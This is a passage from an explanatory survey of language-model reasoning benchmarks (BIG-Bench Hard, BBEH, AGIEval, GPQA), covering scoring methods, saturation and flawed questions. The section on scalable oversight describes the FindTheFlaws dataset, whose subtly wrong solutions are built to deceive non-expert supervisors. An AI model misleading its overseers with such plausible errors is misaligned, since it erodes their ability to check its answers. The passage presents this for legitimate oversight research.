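A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to name Claire's partner immediately, it must work through all three swaps before it writes the first token of its answer. If it can write out the table first, each row takes one simple step, and the model can read the earlier rows. A recall question has no intermediate results to write down, which fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that a chain of thought adds little on most of MMLU.

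The early results on BBH showed the same pattern. In 2022, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not beat the average human rater when they answered directly. When Suzgun and colleagues put three worked solutions in the prompt, Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, improved more than PaLM or OpenAI's InstructGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex's high average came from large gains on the algorithmic tasks, such as Boolean expressions, and that it gained little or got worse on natural-language tasks.

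Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the worked solutions had to make sense, by making the reasoning illogical but keeping the right final answers. In one Boolean example, they wrote that "not not True" equals "not True" because English doesn't permit multiple negatives. Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. The original prompts already contained a few mistakes, such as multiplying −61 by −3 to get 123 instead of 183.

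The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by getting Codex to write out steps. The experiment measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether Codex's own steps were logical. The altered Boolean example still gave the correct order of operations, so it contained some useful guidance. The experiment tested only Codex.

Models still do badly on these puzzles if they cannot write out their reasoning. *Don't Train It, Write It* examines six subtasks, which cover tracking shuffled objects (in three sizes), evaluating Boolean expressions, following directions, and working out who is lying. The test takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without a chain of thought. Like the Open LLM Leaderboard, it rescales each subtask so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Perfect answers on all six would have raised the 24-subtask average by 21.37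 points for a Qwen model and 22.52 for a Gemma model. Six subtasks can contribute at most 25 points to that average, so the models averaged about 14.5 and 10 out of 100 on them.

The experimenters also tried chain-of-thought prompts, including some that spelled out the algorithm, before describing an ability as absent. This precaution is sensible, since a trained model may score higher only because it has started to write out its steps.

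Worked examples help less once a model has learned to reason at length. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on computer-generated puzzles. Before training, three worked examples raised the model's BBH score from 65.9% to 70.4%. After training, three examples lowered it from 75.2% to 73.2%. The paper suggests that copying the style of the examples can work less well than the model's own way of reasoning.

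BBH is not very far out-of-distribution for this model. He and colleagues generated the training puzzles from a list of topics drawn partly from sample BBH questions, including Boolean evaluation, date calculation and direction tracking. The puzzles were new, but they had much more in common with BBH than a set of algebra problems would.

### Eleven skills and several weaknesses

Kazemi and colleagues identified 11 skills that a model needs to do well on the 23 tasks. The table matches each skill with a task that uses it, although most tasks use more than one.

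| Skill | Example of a BBH task | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding time | Temporal sequences | Very little |
| Understanding space and geometry | Navigate | Very little |
| Common sense | Disambiguation QA (what a pronoun refers to) | How people usually behave |
| Humour | Ruin names | What people find funny |
| Understanding causes | Causal judgement | How people assign causes |
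| Knowledge of the world | Sports understanding | Facts about sport |
| Deductive logic | Web of lies | Very little |
| Knowledge of language | Hyperbaton (the order of adjectives) | The usual order in English |
| Counting and filtering | Object counting | Which objects belong to a category |
| Data structures and algorithms | Dyck languages (closing brackets) | Very little |
| Arithmetic | Multistep arithmetic | Very little |

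As with MMLU, a higher total after mathematics training may come only from the nearest tasks, such as multistep arithmetic.

Kazemi and colleagues also describe several weaknesses. Eight of the tasks have only two possible answers, and five more have at most five. Guessing would therefore average at least 22% over the 23 tasks, even if it never succeeded on the other ten. Some questions also have shortcuts. In the geometric-shapes task, for example, the model reads drawing commands and names the shape. If exactly three of the commands draw a line, the answer is always a triangle, so a model can count those commands instead of working out the shape. The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters, and usually take only a few steps to solve.

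By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BBH, and companies had stopped reporting it for new models. It is still useful for smaller models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 65.9%.

As on MMLU, formatting can distort the scores. An earlier paper reported a score of 62.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three examples, but its program looked for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is" and missed answers worded slightly differently. He and colleagues told the model to mark its answer clearly and accepted more forms of it, which raised the score to 70.4%. This 7.7-point increase required no training, and it is almost as large as the 9.3 points that training added in the test without examples.

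### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) by replacing each BBH task with a harder one that tests similar skills. Each task has 200 questions, except one that has 120. The inputs are about six times as long as BBH's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were about seven times as long as its answers to BBH.

Some replacements add steps to the same kind of puzzle. In the new shuffled-objects task, the list of swaps is far longer and may refer back to an earlier swap as "Action 1". Others change the rules so that familiar knowledge no longer works. The word-sorting task includes questions with an altered alphabet, such as one where *r* and *p* have changed places. The adjective task in BBH requires the normal English order, but in BBEH the model has to infer a new order from examples. The replacement for sports understanding instead requires more knowledge of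 sport.

Kazemi and colleagues tested each draft task on two Gemini models and made it harder until both scored below 70%. Lengthening the Boolean expressions did not work, because one model wrote a line of Python that solved them at any length. The team then replaced some of the values with statements, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" in place of "true". This stopped the shortcut, but the task now required a little factual knowledge, which it had not before. The team acknowledges that testing drafts on the two Gemini models biases the benchmark towards those models' weaknesses and may make comparisons with other models unfair.

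### The adjusted harmonic mean

An ordinary average can look respectable when a model does very well on some tasks and fails on others. Kazemi and colleagues wanted a score that rewards consistent ability, so they chose the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. A single score of zero would make the ordinary harmonic mean zero, so they first add 1 to every accuracy. For *n* tasks with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₙ in percent, the adjusted harmonic mean is

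*H* = *n* / [1/(*a*₁ + 1) + … + 1/(*a*ₙ + 1)].

A model that scores 50% on each of two tasks has the same ordinary average as one that scores 90% and 10%. The adjusted harmonic mean, which adds 1 to each score, is 51 for the first model and 2 / (1/91 + 1/11), or about 19.6, for the second.

At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the best general-purpose model, with a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the best reasoning model, with 44.8%. Their micro averages, the share of all questions answered correctly, were higher, at 23.9% and 54.2%. The two methods can also rank models differently. DeepSeek R1 had a higher micro average than Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 34.9%, but a harmonic mean of only 6.8% because it scored zero on two of the 23 tasks. Each zero adds 1 to the formula's denominator, so two zeros keep the result below 23/2, or 11.5%, however well the model does on the other tasks.

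A model that can reason may still score very low because it fails to produce an answer. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below chance came mostly from models that ran out of space or began to produce meaningless text before answering. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy on BBEH for Llama-3.3 70B (20.3%) and Skywork-OR1 32B (20.2%), but harmonic means of 8.7% and 5.3%. The scoring program found no answer in 4.3% of Llama's responses and 49.6% of Skywork's. About 40% of Skywork's readable answers were correct, although they may have been to easier questions. Missing answers lower the harmonic mean more if they are concentrated in a few tasks.

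Later papers differ in how they average BBEH scores. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses BBEH as an out-of-distribution test and reports the adjusted harmonic mean, while He and colleagues report the micro average. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Kazemi and colleagues found an adjusted harmonic mean of 3.0% and a micro average of 12.5%, so a reader who confused the two could mistake the difference for a fourfold improvement.

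Scores on BBEH have risen quickly since its launch. On October 22, 2026, Price Per Token's *BBEH Leaderboard* (2026), which uses results from the evaluation company LayerLens, ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash first with 67.3%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 64.9% and GPT-5 with 64.1%. V4 Flash's lead is surprising because it is the smaller of the two DeepSeek models and had its reasoning mode off. Differences in settings or output limits may have contributed. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scores higher, at 74.4%. Its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, has 19.3% on the same scale, close to the micro average of 18.8% that Kazemi and colleagues found for it and far from its harmonic mean of 4.9%. The 74.4% should therefore be compared with o3-mini's micro average of 54.2%, not its harmonic mean of 44.8%. BBEH still leaves these models room to improve, but much less than it did in early 2025.

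### Opposite movements inside one average

Gains and losses on different subtasks can cancel out in a BBH average, just as they can in an average over several benchmarks. In an invented example, training a model on mathematics changes its scores as follows and leaves every other subtask unchanged.

| Subtask | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled objects, three | 80 | 92 | +12 |
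| Shuffled objects, five | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| Shuffled objects, seven | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Causal judgement | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| Movie recommendation | 75 | 63 | −12 |
| Ruin names | 72 | 60 | −12 |

After the training, the model is better at following a sequence of changes but worse at three tasks that depend on knowledge of people and films. These effects cancel out in the BBH average over 27 subtasks. If the researcher counts shuffled objects as one task, the average over 23 tasks falls by about one point.

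Real models differ in this way too. On BBEH, o3-mini answered 54.2% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 22.3%. Most of o3-mini's lead came from formal tasks such as object counting, where it scored 90.0% to GPT-4o's 6.5%. The two models tied at 54.0% on causal understanding, and o3-mini did worse at recognising sarcasm, scoring 24.0% to GPT-4o's 38.5%. The models differ in other ways besides reasoning training, so this comparison cannot show that such training makes a model worse at recognising sarcasm.

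He et al. made a more informative comparison, testing the same model before and after training. Its micro average on BBEH rose from 11.2% to 14.3%. Always giving the most common answer to each task would have scored 13.1%, so the overall result is not impressive. The results on individual tasks are more useful, with the trained model clearly better on six of the 23 and clearly worse on one.

Finding such differences requires enough questions per task. To save computing time, *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* uses a sample of 135 BBH questions, five from each of the 27 subtasks, with four attempts per question. That may be enough for a rough overall score, but each question accounts for 20 percentage points of its subtask's score.

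## AGIEval: examinations written for people

AGIEval is a set of 20 tasks taken mostly from examinations that people sit to enter a university or a profession. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) argued in *AGIEval* that most benchmarks of the time were artificial datasets, each built to test a particular machine skill. They preferred official examinations because millions of people take them and institutions already rely on the results. Many questions require careful reading, others require knowledge of law, chemistry or history, and almost a quarter are mathematics problems.

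AGIEval includes only multiple-choice and short fill-in questions, which a program can mark, and leaves out essays. It has 8,062 questions, 3,331 in the English tasks and 4,731 in the Chinese ones. Many came from existing research collections. For example, the part labelled GRE and GMAT (two admission tests for postgraduate study) consists of 254 algebra word problems from AQuA-RAT, with nothing from the verbal sections.

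| Examination | Tasks and number of questions | Language | Average human score | Top human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (US university admission) | Mathematics 220, English 206 | English | 66 | 94 |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | Logic puzzles 230, short arguments 510, reading 260 | English | 56 | 91 |
| GRE and GMAT | AQuA-RAT 254 | English | 85 | 100 |
| US school mathematics competitions | MATH 1,000 | English | 40 | 90 |
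| Chinese civil service | LogiQA 651, and an English translation 651 | Both | 88 Chinese, 86 English | 96 Chinese, 95 English |
| Chinese lawyer qualification | Legal knowledge 1,000, case analysis 1,000 | Chinese | 71 and 58 | 78 and 85 |
| Gaokao (Chinese university admission) | Nine tasks in eight subjects, 2,080 in all | Chinese | 64 to 73 | 85 to 96 |

The human scores are rough. For MATH, LogiQA and the lawyer examination, Zhong and colleagues took them from earlier publications. For the others, they converted the examination scores of the median candidate and the top 1% to percentages of full marks, which is why all three LSAT tasks have the same human scores. These percentages can differ from the share of questions answered correctly. SAT sections, for example, are marked from 200 to 800, so the lowest possible mark becomes 25%.

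Full examination marks may also include essays, which the models did not write. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a benchmark built from Polish examinations, acknowledges the same problem. Its models answered only closed questions, while the published human scores also cover open ones.

### A puzzle about a bookcase

One LSAT puzzle in the AGIEval paper concerns eight books and a bookcase with three shelves. Each shelf must hold at least two books, and the bottom shelf must hold more than the top one. If *t*, *m* and *b* are the numbers of books on the top, middle and bottom shelves, then

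*t* + *m* + *b* = 8, where *t*, *m* and *b* are at least 2 and *b* > *t*.

If the top shelf held three books, the bottom would need at least four and the middle at least two, for a total of nine. The top shelf must therefore hold exactly two. That leaves six for the other shelves, with at least three on the bottom, so the only possibilities from top to bottom are 2, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 3.

LSAT questions often use the phrase "could be true except" to ask for the statement that cannot be true. Here "the top shelf holds three books" would be the right choice, and "the middle shelf holds three books" would be wrong because it could be true. A candidate doesn't need to know any law, but someone who reads "at least two" as "exactly two", or overlooks "except", will probably fail.

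ChatGPT interpreted the "except" wording correctly and worked out that the bottom shelf needed at least three books and the top could hold at most two. It did worse with some other conditions. One puzzle had the rule that if Myers is on a team, neither Ortega nor Paine can be. ChatGPT rejected a team of Ortega, Paine, Thomson and Zayre for including Ortega and Paine, although Myers wasn't on it.

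The SAT English task gives a rough measure of how much reading matters. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 88.8% with the passage and 51.0% without it, a difference of about 38 points. Without the passage, it may have relied on the options, general knowledge or memory. Five solved examples raised its score without the passage to 63.6%.

### What GPT-4 could do in 2023

GPT-4's best-known results on AGIEval are 95.0% on SAT mathematics and 92.5% on Gaokao English. It wrote a chain of thought for both, without seeing solved examples. The mathematics result depended heavily on the chain of thought, since GPT-4 scored only 64.6% when it answered directly.

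It did badly on several other tasks. With a chain of thought, it scored 45.5% on Gaokao physics, 34.4% on the LSAT puzzles and 15.3% on fill-in mathematics questions from the Gaokao. It scored about 30% on the two law tasks, where some questions had more than one correct option. If any combination of four options can be right, a question has 15 possible answers, so 30% is further above chance than it would be if every question had one correct option.

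To find out why models failed, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to examine ChatGPT's wrong answers. The experts gave each explanation a 1 or a 0 for

- understanding the question,
- recalling the necessary knowledge or formula,
- reasoning correctly, and
- calculating correctly.

Annotators scored ChatGPT's answers on understanding, knowledge, reasoning and calculation, skipping knowledge or calculation for tasks that hardly need it. ChatGPT usually understood the question, and reasoning was the weakest of the four. It often lacked knowledge of law, biology and physics. It calculated better in mathematics than in chemistry, where it had trouble substituting elements into equations.

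These results cover only ChatGPT's mistakes, so they don't measure how well it reasons in general. The paper also reports a sample of 100 wrong answers per task, which cannot be right for every task. ChatGPT scored 70.9% on the 220 SAT mathematics questions, so it got only 64 wrong.

### Five averages from the same answers

An AGIEval average depends on which tasks it includes and how it weights them. The table below gives five averages of GPT-4's results with a chain of thought and no solved examples. The first is published, and the others are calculated from the published task scores.

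| What the average includes | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Published average | 58.4 |
| All 20 tasks, with equal weight for each task | 60.0 |
| All 8,062 questions, with equal weight for each question | 54.5 |
| The eight English tasks | 70.0 |
| The twelve Chinese tasks | 53.4 |

The published average is lower than the 20-task average because it also counts the SAT English test without its passages. Weighting by question lowers the score further, since the two law tasks make up a quarter of the questions but only a tenth of the tasks.

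GPT-4 scored almost 17 points higher on the English tasks than on the Chinese ones, but the gap is weak evidence about its command of the two languages because the examinations differ. The Chinese part includes law questions and fill-in Gaokao mathematics, and the English part has nothing equivalent to the law tasks. Only LogiQA has the same questions in both languages. On LogiQA, GPT-4 scored 57.8% in English and 57.5% in Chinese with a chain of thought, and 49.3% in English and 58.8% in Chinese when it answered directly.

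Zhong and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought helps more in English than in Chinese. The LogiQA results support this, but their second example, mathematics, is weaker evidence. On multiple-choice Gaokao mathematics, a chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's score from 36.5% to 33.3% but raised GPT-4's from 47.0% to 50.7%.

Later scores may also come from a different version of the test. According to the public *AGIEval* repository, version 1.1 added newer Gaokao science questions and gave every multiple-choice question a single correct answer. The English tasks did not change. Given solved examples, GPT-4o scored 71.4% on the English part of this version, 71.9% on the Chinese part and 69.0% overall. The overall score can be lower than both parts because it includes two fill-in tasks, MATH and fill-in Gaokao mathematics, that the English and Chinese rankings leave out.

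### How much of AGIEval is mathematics

Five of AGIEval's 20 tasks test mathematics, so they are at most near out-of-distribution for a model trained on mathematics. They contain 1,943 questions, 24% of the total. In the English part, mathematics makes up three of the eight tasks and 44% of the questions.

Two of these tasks come from MATH and AQuA-RAT, collections with worked solutions that researchers also use for training. MATH500 is drawn from MATH too, so a researcher who trains on all of MATH except those 500 problems would be training on most of AGIEval's MATH task. The law tasks carry a similar risk, because Zhong and colleagues took their questions from the public training set of an earlier collection whose test set was private. Anyone using AGIEval as a distant test should therefore search the training data for its questions first.

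A better average on the English-language tasks may come almost entirely from mathematics. When GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought, its average over the eight tasks rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and the three mathematics tasks accounted for 9.4 points of that 9.9-point gain. LogiQA also improved, but the LSAT tasks hardly changed and SAT English got slightly worse. Training that only taught a model to write out its steps could raise the average in the same way.

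Mathematics has much more weight in AGIEval than in MMLU. A 13-point gain on mathematics alone would raise the average of AGIEval's eight English tasks by almost five points. To find out whether mathematics training improved performance on tasks unlike mathematics, a researcher should look at the LSAT, LogiQA and SAT English scores separately.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Developers still report AGIEval, but they disagree about what it measures. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *No Second Run* (2026) list the English part under reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, lists it under general knowledge, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists AGIEval under world knowledge. The table shows some of their results. A base model is one that has not yet had post-training.

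| Report | Part of AGIEval | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | English | Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 92.2 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | English | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 89.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | No part specified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | 83.1 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | English | Nemotron 3 Ultra, base model | 78.7 |

The highest of these scores, 92.2%, is from a model trained to reason at length, so it isn't comparable with the base models' scores. Scores can also differ between tests of nearly the same base model. DeepSeek reported 80.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2's base model without solved examples. Nvidia reported 70.1% for the experimental version of that model on the English part, with three or five examples and a chain of thought. The choice of questions, the prompts and the scoring program could all have contributed to the 10-point difference.

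DeepSeek's results also cast some doubt on the "world knowledge" label. Its larger V4 base model beat the smaller one by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, but by only 0.5 points on AGIEval and 0.6 on BBH. If AGIEval depended mainly on the facts that the larger model had gained, the gap there would probably be wider. But the gap on MMLU was also only 1.4 points, so the small differences may partly be because both models already do well on multiple-choice tests.

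AGIEval's English part is close to saturation for reasoning models. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the five best models were within about 4 points of each other on it, but spread over almost 10 points on GPQA. The English part is more useful for small base models. *Think Twice* (2026) reports English scores from 18.5% to 60.2% for 16 of them, and the lowest is no better than guessing.

### Whether human examinations suit models

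In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to treating a model's examination score as a measure of a human ability. Psychologists and examiners calibrate a test on a particular group of people, and the score may mean something else for anyone outside that group. The SAT, for instance, would be a poor test of a young child's ability.

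The technical requirement is measurement invariance. Let *X* be the answers to a test, *ξ* the ability it should measure and *g* the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant for that group if, at every level of ability *y*,

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where *F* is the distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing the group should tell us nothing more about the likely answers. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check this before comparing models with people.

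GPT-4's uneven scores are a reason to take the objection seriously. It got 85.1% on LSAT reading but 34.4% on LSAT puzzles, where guessing among five options would give 20%. A single LSAT mark is useful if candidates who read well also tend to be reasonable at puzzles, but for GPT-4 it would leave out most of what a user needs to know.

Misreading such scores can cause practical harm. Sühr and colleagues worry that news of models passing the bar examination encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises an older objection, that developers know what kinds of task a human test contains and can build the solutions into a system. It argues that tests of generality should look at how a system acquires new skills and disregard what it already knows.

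The main argument for examinations is that they set a standard from outside AI research. Examiners wrote the questions to decide who may study or practise, and model developers had no say in them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal examination, considers such examinations especially instructive because they test both knowledge of the law and the ability to apply it. It also warns that claims of "passing" are easy to overstate. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) uses Korean licensing examinations as a practical standard for professional knowledge, but concedes that multiple-choice questions cannot cover everything a licence requires.

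Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, which requires no comparison with people. But they argue that invariance can fail between models with different fine-tuning, because the same total score may reflect different abilities. Their objection therefore still applies in part when a researcher compares a model before and after mathematics training.

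## GPQA: graduate science questions that are hard to look up

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that an intelligent person from another field would usually get them wrong, even with a web browser and plenty of time. David Rein and colleagues at New York University and Anthropic released the set in 2023. GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

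### Experts and outsiders

Experts in each subject wrote the questions, each with four options. Other experts, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the same field, then answered them independently. Skilled people from other fields also tried them, with unrestricted access to the web. They had an incentive to do well and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

| Who answered | Accuracy on the main set |
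|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 25% |
| Skilled outsiders with web access | 34% |
| Experts in the field | 65% |
| Experts in the field, after an allowance for some errors | 74% |

Sources disagree about why the experts' score rises from 65% to 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the higher figure as leaving out questions that the experts later considered flawed. But Rein and colleagues, quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, attribute the difference to experts' own mistakes on very hard questions. Their account is better evidence because they built the test. On that reading, the rise reflects how hard the questions are, not faults in 9% of them. The remaining 26% could include both faulty questions and mistakes that the experts never recognised.

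"Google-proof" means only that the outsiders could not find and recognise the right answers in the time they spent. The necessary facts may well be in textbooks and research papers, and a language model has probably trained on many of those.

### The main set and Diamond

The main set has 448 questions, but most published scores now come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. A question qualified for Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly and most of the outsiders did not. According to Vals AI, a company that tests language models, at most one of the three outsiders could have answered correctly.

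If this rule had been applied strictly, the validators would have scored 100% on Diamond. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, gives their accuracy as 81.3%, possibly because Rein and colleagues accepted some questions where an expert chose the wrong option and later recognised the mistake. Even 81.3% may be too high as a human baseline. Rein and colleagues selected questions partly by whether the validators succeeded on them, so two new experts would probably do somewhat worse.

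Papers and websites often confuse the two sets. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GPQA-Diamond as a dataset of 448 questions, but its results come from the smaller set of 198. It reports scores of 22.7% and 30.3% for two models, which correspond to 45 and 60 correct answers out of 198. No whole number of correct answers out of 448 gives either percentage. Mercor's leaderboard page, *GPQA Diamond*, gives both sizes for the same test.

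Sources also mix up the human baselines. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gives the main set's 65% and 34% as Diamond's baselines in *All evaluations*, its list of the tests it runs. The UK AI Security Institute gives an expert baseline of 69.7% in *GPQA*, the documentation for its version of the test. In December 2025, the institute measured a score of 71.7% on Diamond for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That score is above an expert baseline of 65% or 69.7% but below one of 81.3%.

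### What a question requires

This invented question is structured like a GPQA question but is easier than most. A bacterial gene has acquired two early stop codons, three-letter signals that end the production of a protein. The first is UAG, called amber, and the second is UAA, called ochre. One strain of the bacterium has an amber suppressor, a molecule that, 30% of the time, gets production past any stop codon it can read. Another strain has an ochre suppressor, which does the same 10% of the time. How often does each strain complete the protein?

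The specialist fact is that an amber suppressor reads only UAG, while an ochre suppressor reads both UAA and UAG. Production has to get past both codons, so the two probabilities must be multiplied:

Amber strain: 0.3 × 0 = 0.

Ochre strain: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Each wrong option matches a plausible mistake about the suppressors.

| What the test-taker believes | Amber strain | Ochre strain |
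|---|---|---|
| Each suppressor reads only its own codon | 0% | 0% |
| Each suppressor reads both codons | 9% | 1% |
| Amber reads both, ochre reads only UAA | 9% | 0% |
| Amber reads only UAG, ochre reads both (correct) | 0% | 1% |

Without knowing the fact, even someone who reasons perfectly cannot rule out any of the four options. Knowing it is not enough, because the reader still has to see that the amber strain fails at the second codon and that the ochre strain must succeed twice. An outsider could find the fact with a web search, but only after realising that the two suppressors differ. Real GPQA questions usually need more obscure knowledge and more steps of reasoning.

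From the New World argues that GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark, because its builders selected questions that bright generalists cannot answer. The non-experts' low score does show that specialist knowledge is necessary, but the experts' mistakes suggest that it often isn't enough.

Training experiments also suggest that reasoning matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game. Its score on Diamond rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, although the game contains no biology, physics or chemistry. The model presumably had much of the scientific knowledge already and became better at using it. Some of the gain could also come from presenting answers more clearly, since the model had no earlier post-training.

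### Supervising a system that knows more

Rein and colleagues intended GPQA for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that can answer questions their supervisors cannot. Most users lack the training a chemist would use to check a model's answer about chemistry, for example. Researchers have proposed ways to help them, such as having the model explain its answer or having two models argue for different answers. Testing these methods requires questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone but whose correct answers the experimenter knows.

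Non-experts score 34% on GPQA by themselves, while experts score 65%. An experimenter can give non-experts a model's help and see whether their score gets closer to the experts'. The experimenter can also use the answer key to see when that help led them to a wrong answer.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a dataset built for this kind of research from 191 Diamond questions. It includes flawed solutions that lead to wrong answers. Experts made the errors in some of these subtler, to deceive a non-expert with time to look up formulas and use a calculator. A supervisor or a second model can then try to find the error. The dataset remains useful when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because experimenters don't have to wait for a model to make a mistake on its own.

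### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported 96% on Diamond for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By June 2026, according to LabIndex, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already measured 94.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three scores are well above the 81.3% that LabIndex gives for the expert validators.

Developers' own figures for Diamond have been fairly reliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared them with its own results. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch measured 84.8%, while DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 and Epoch measured 71.7%. Both differences are within the error margin of a 198-question test.

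A poorly chosen setting can have a much larger effect. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a Diamond test in which each model could write at most 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of the 198 questions right, or 41%, because the scoring program could not read 103 of its responses. Of the other 95 responses, 86% were correct. The experimenters raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and reran the 103 questions with unreadable responses, but 13 still had no usable answer, which alone kept the model's score below 94%.

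In its tests, Epoch AI gives no credit for GPQA Diamond answers in the wrong format, so a model can score below chance.

The amount of reasoning probably matters as well. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% and took 70 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% and took about two minutes. Server speed could explain part of the time difference, but GPT-5.1 probably wrote far less reasoning. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could do with more reasoning.

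### Faulty questions and the highest meaningful score

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts invalid benchmark questions into three groups: ambiguous questions, questions with a wrong answer key, and questions whose answers the scoring program marks incorrectly. A more tolerant scoring program can fix the last problem. The other two limit the score a model can reach by knowing the science.

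A question enters Diamond only if both experts choose the listed answer, which should remove most questions with wrong answer keys. But most outsiders must also fail the question, and this favors questions with wrong keys, as discarding easy questions did for MMLU-Pro. The expert requirement is probably the stronger filter, but some faulty questions have survived.

The expert validators for *FindTheFlaws* disagreed with the question writers on seven of the 198 questions, and the project marked these as unreliable. One of the original GPQA validators had already doubted several of them. If all seven are faulty, a model that answers the other 191 correctly and guesses on the seven would score about 97%.

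Epoch AI's estimate is higher. According to LabIndex, Epoch thinks about 8% of Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96% is above that. It got about 190 questions right, so if 16 questions were faulty, its answers must have matched the key on at least eight of them. Random guessing would match about four. Epoch's estimate may be too high, or the model may have worked out what the writer of an unclear question intended. Its training data could also have included some of the answers. Whatever the reason, a further rise from 96% to 98% would be weak evidence that a model is better at science.

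Few people are qualified to check the suspicious questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) instead looks for unusual statistical patterns in many models' answers. It flags six of the 165 Diamond questions it covers. Weaker models answer these six almost at random, while stronger models tend to agree on an option that the answer key marks as wrong.

That pattern could come from an error in the answer key or from an especially convincing wrong option. GPQA's writers tried to make wrong options convincing, so an expert would need to check the six to confirm that they are errors.

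### Why an index dropped Diamond

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index for comparing models. In June 2026, GPQA made up 6% of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At that weight, scoring 96% instead of 94% on GPQA raised a model's overall score by only 0.12 points. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because of saturation, though it praised the benchmark as an exceptional test of scientific reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, and GPQA Diamond is not among them.

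The September update also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index. Diamond would not have helped with this because its questions are public.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* treats GPQA as the leading example of a kind of test that no longer works for the best models. Such tests consist of short written questions that are easy to mark and that human experts answer better than models, but experts no longer outperform models on GPQA. The essay suggests changing one of these features, for example by adding images or setting tasks that take much longer.

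### Smaller models

Most experiments on rewards and training methods use small open models, which score far below the ceiling. The table shows scores on Diamond from three studies that trained models on mathematics or arithmetic. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The results for Qwen3-4B and the two 1.5B models come from *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which compared outcome and process rewards.

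| Study | Model | What differed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reward | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Ai and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reward | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Ai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Reward | 52.5 | 54.4 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Training method and data | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Training data | 37.2 | 48.5 |
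| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Training data | 38.4 | 63.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | InternLM2.5-20B-Base | Training data | 20.9 | 41.4 |

Hou et al. and Ren et al. both report each model's score before training. Comparisons between studies are unreliable because the models' earlier training and the test settings differed.

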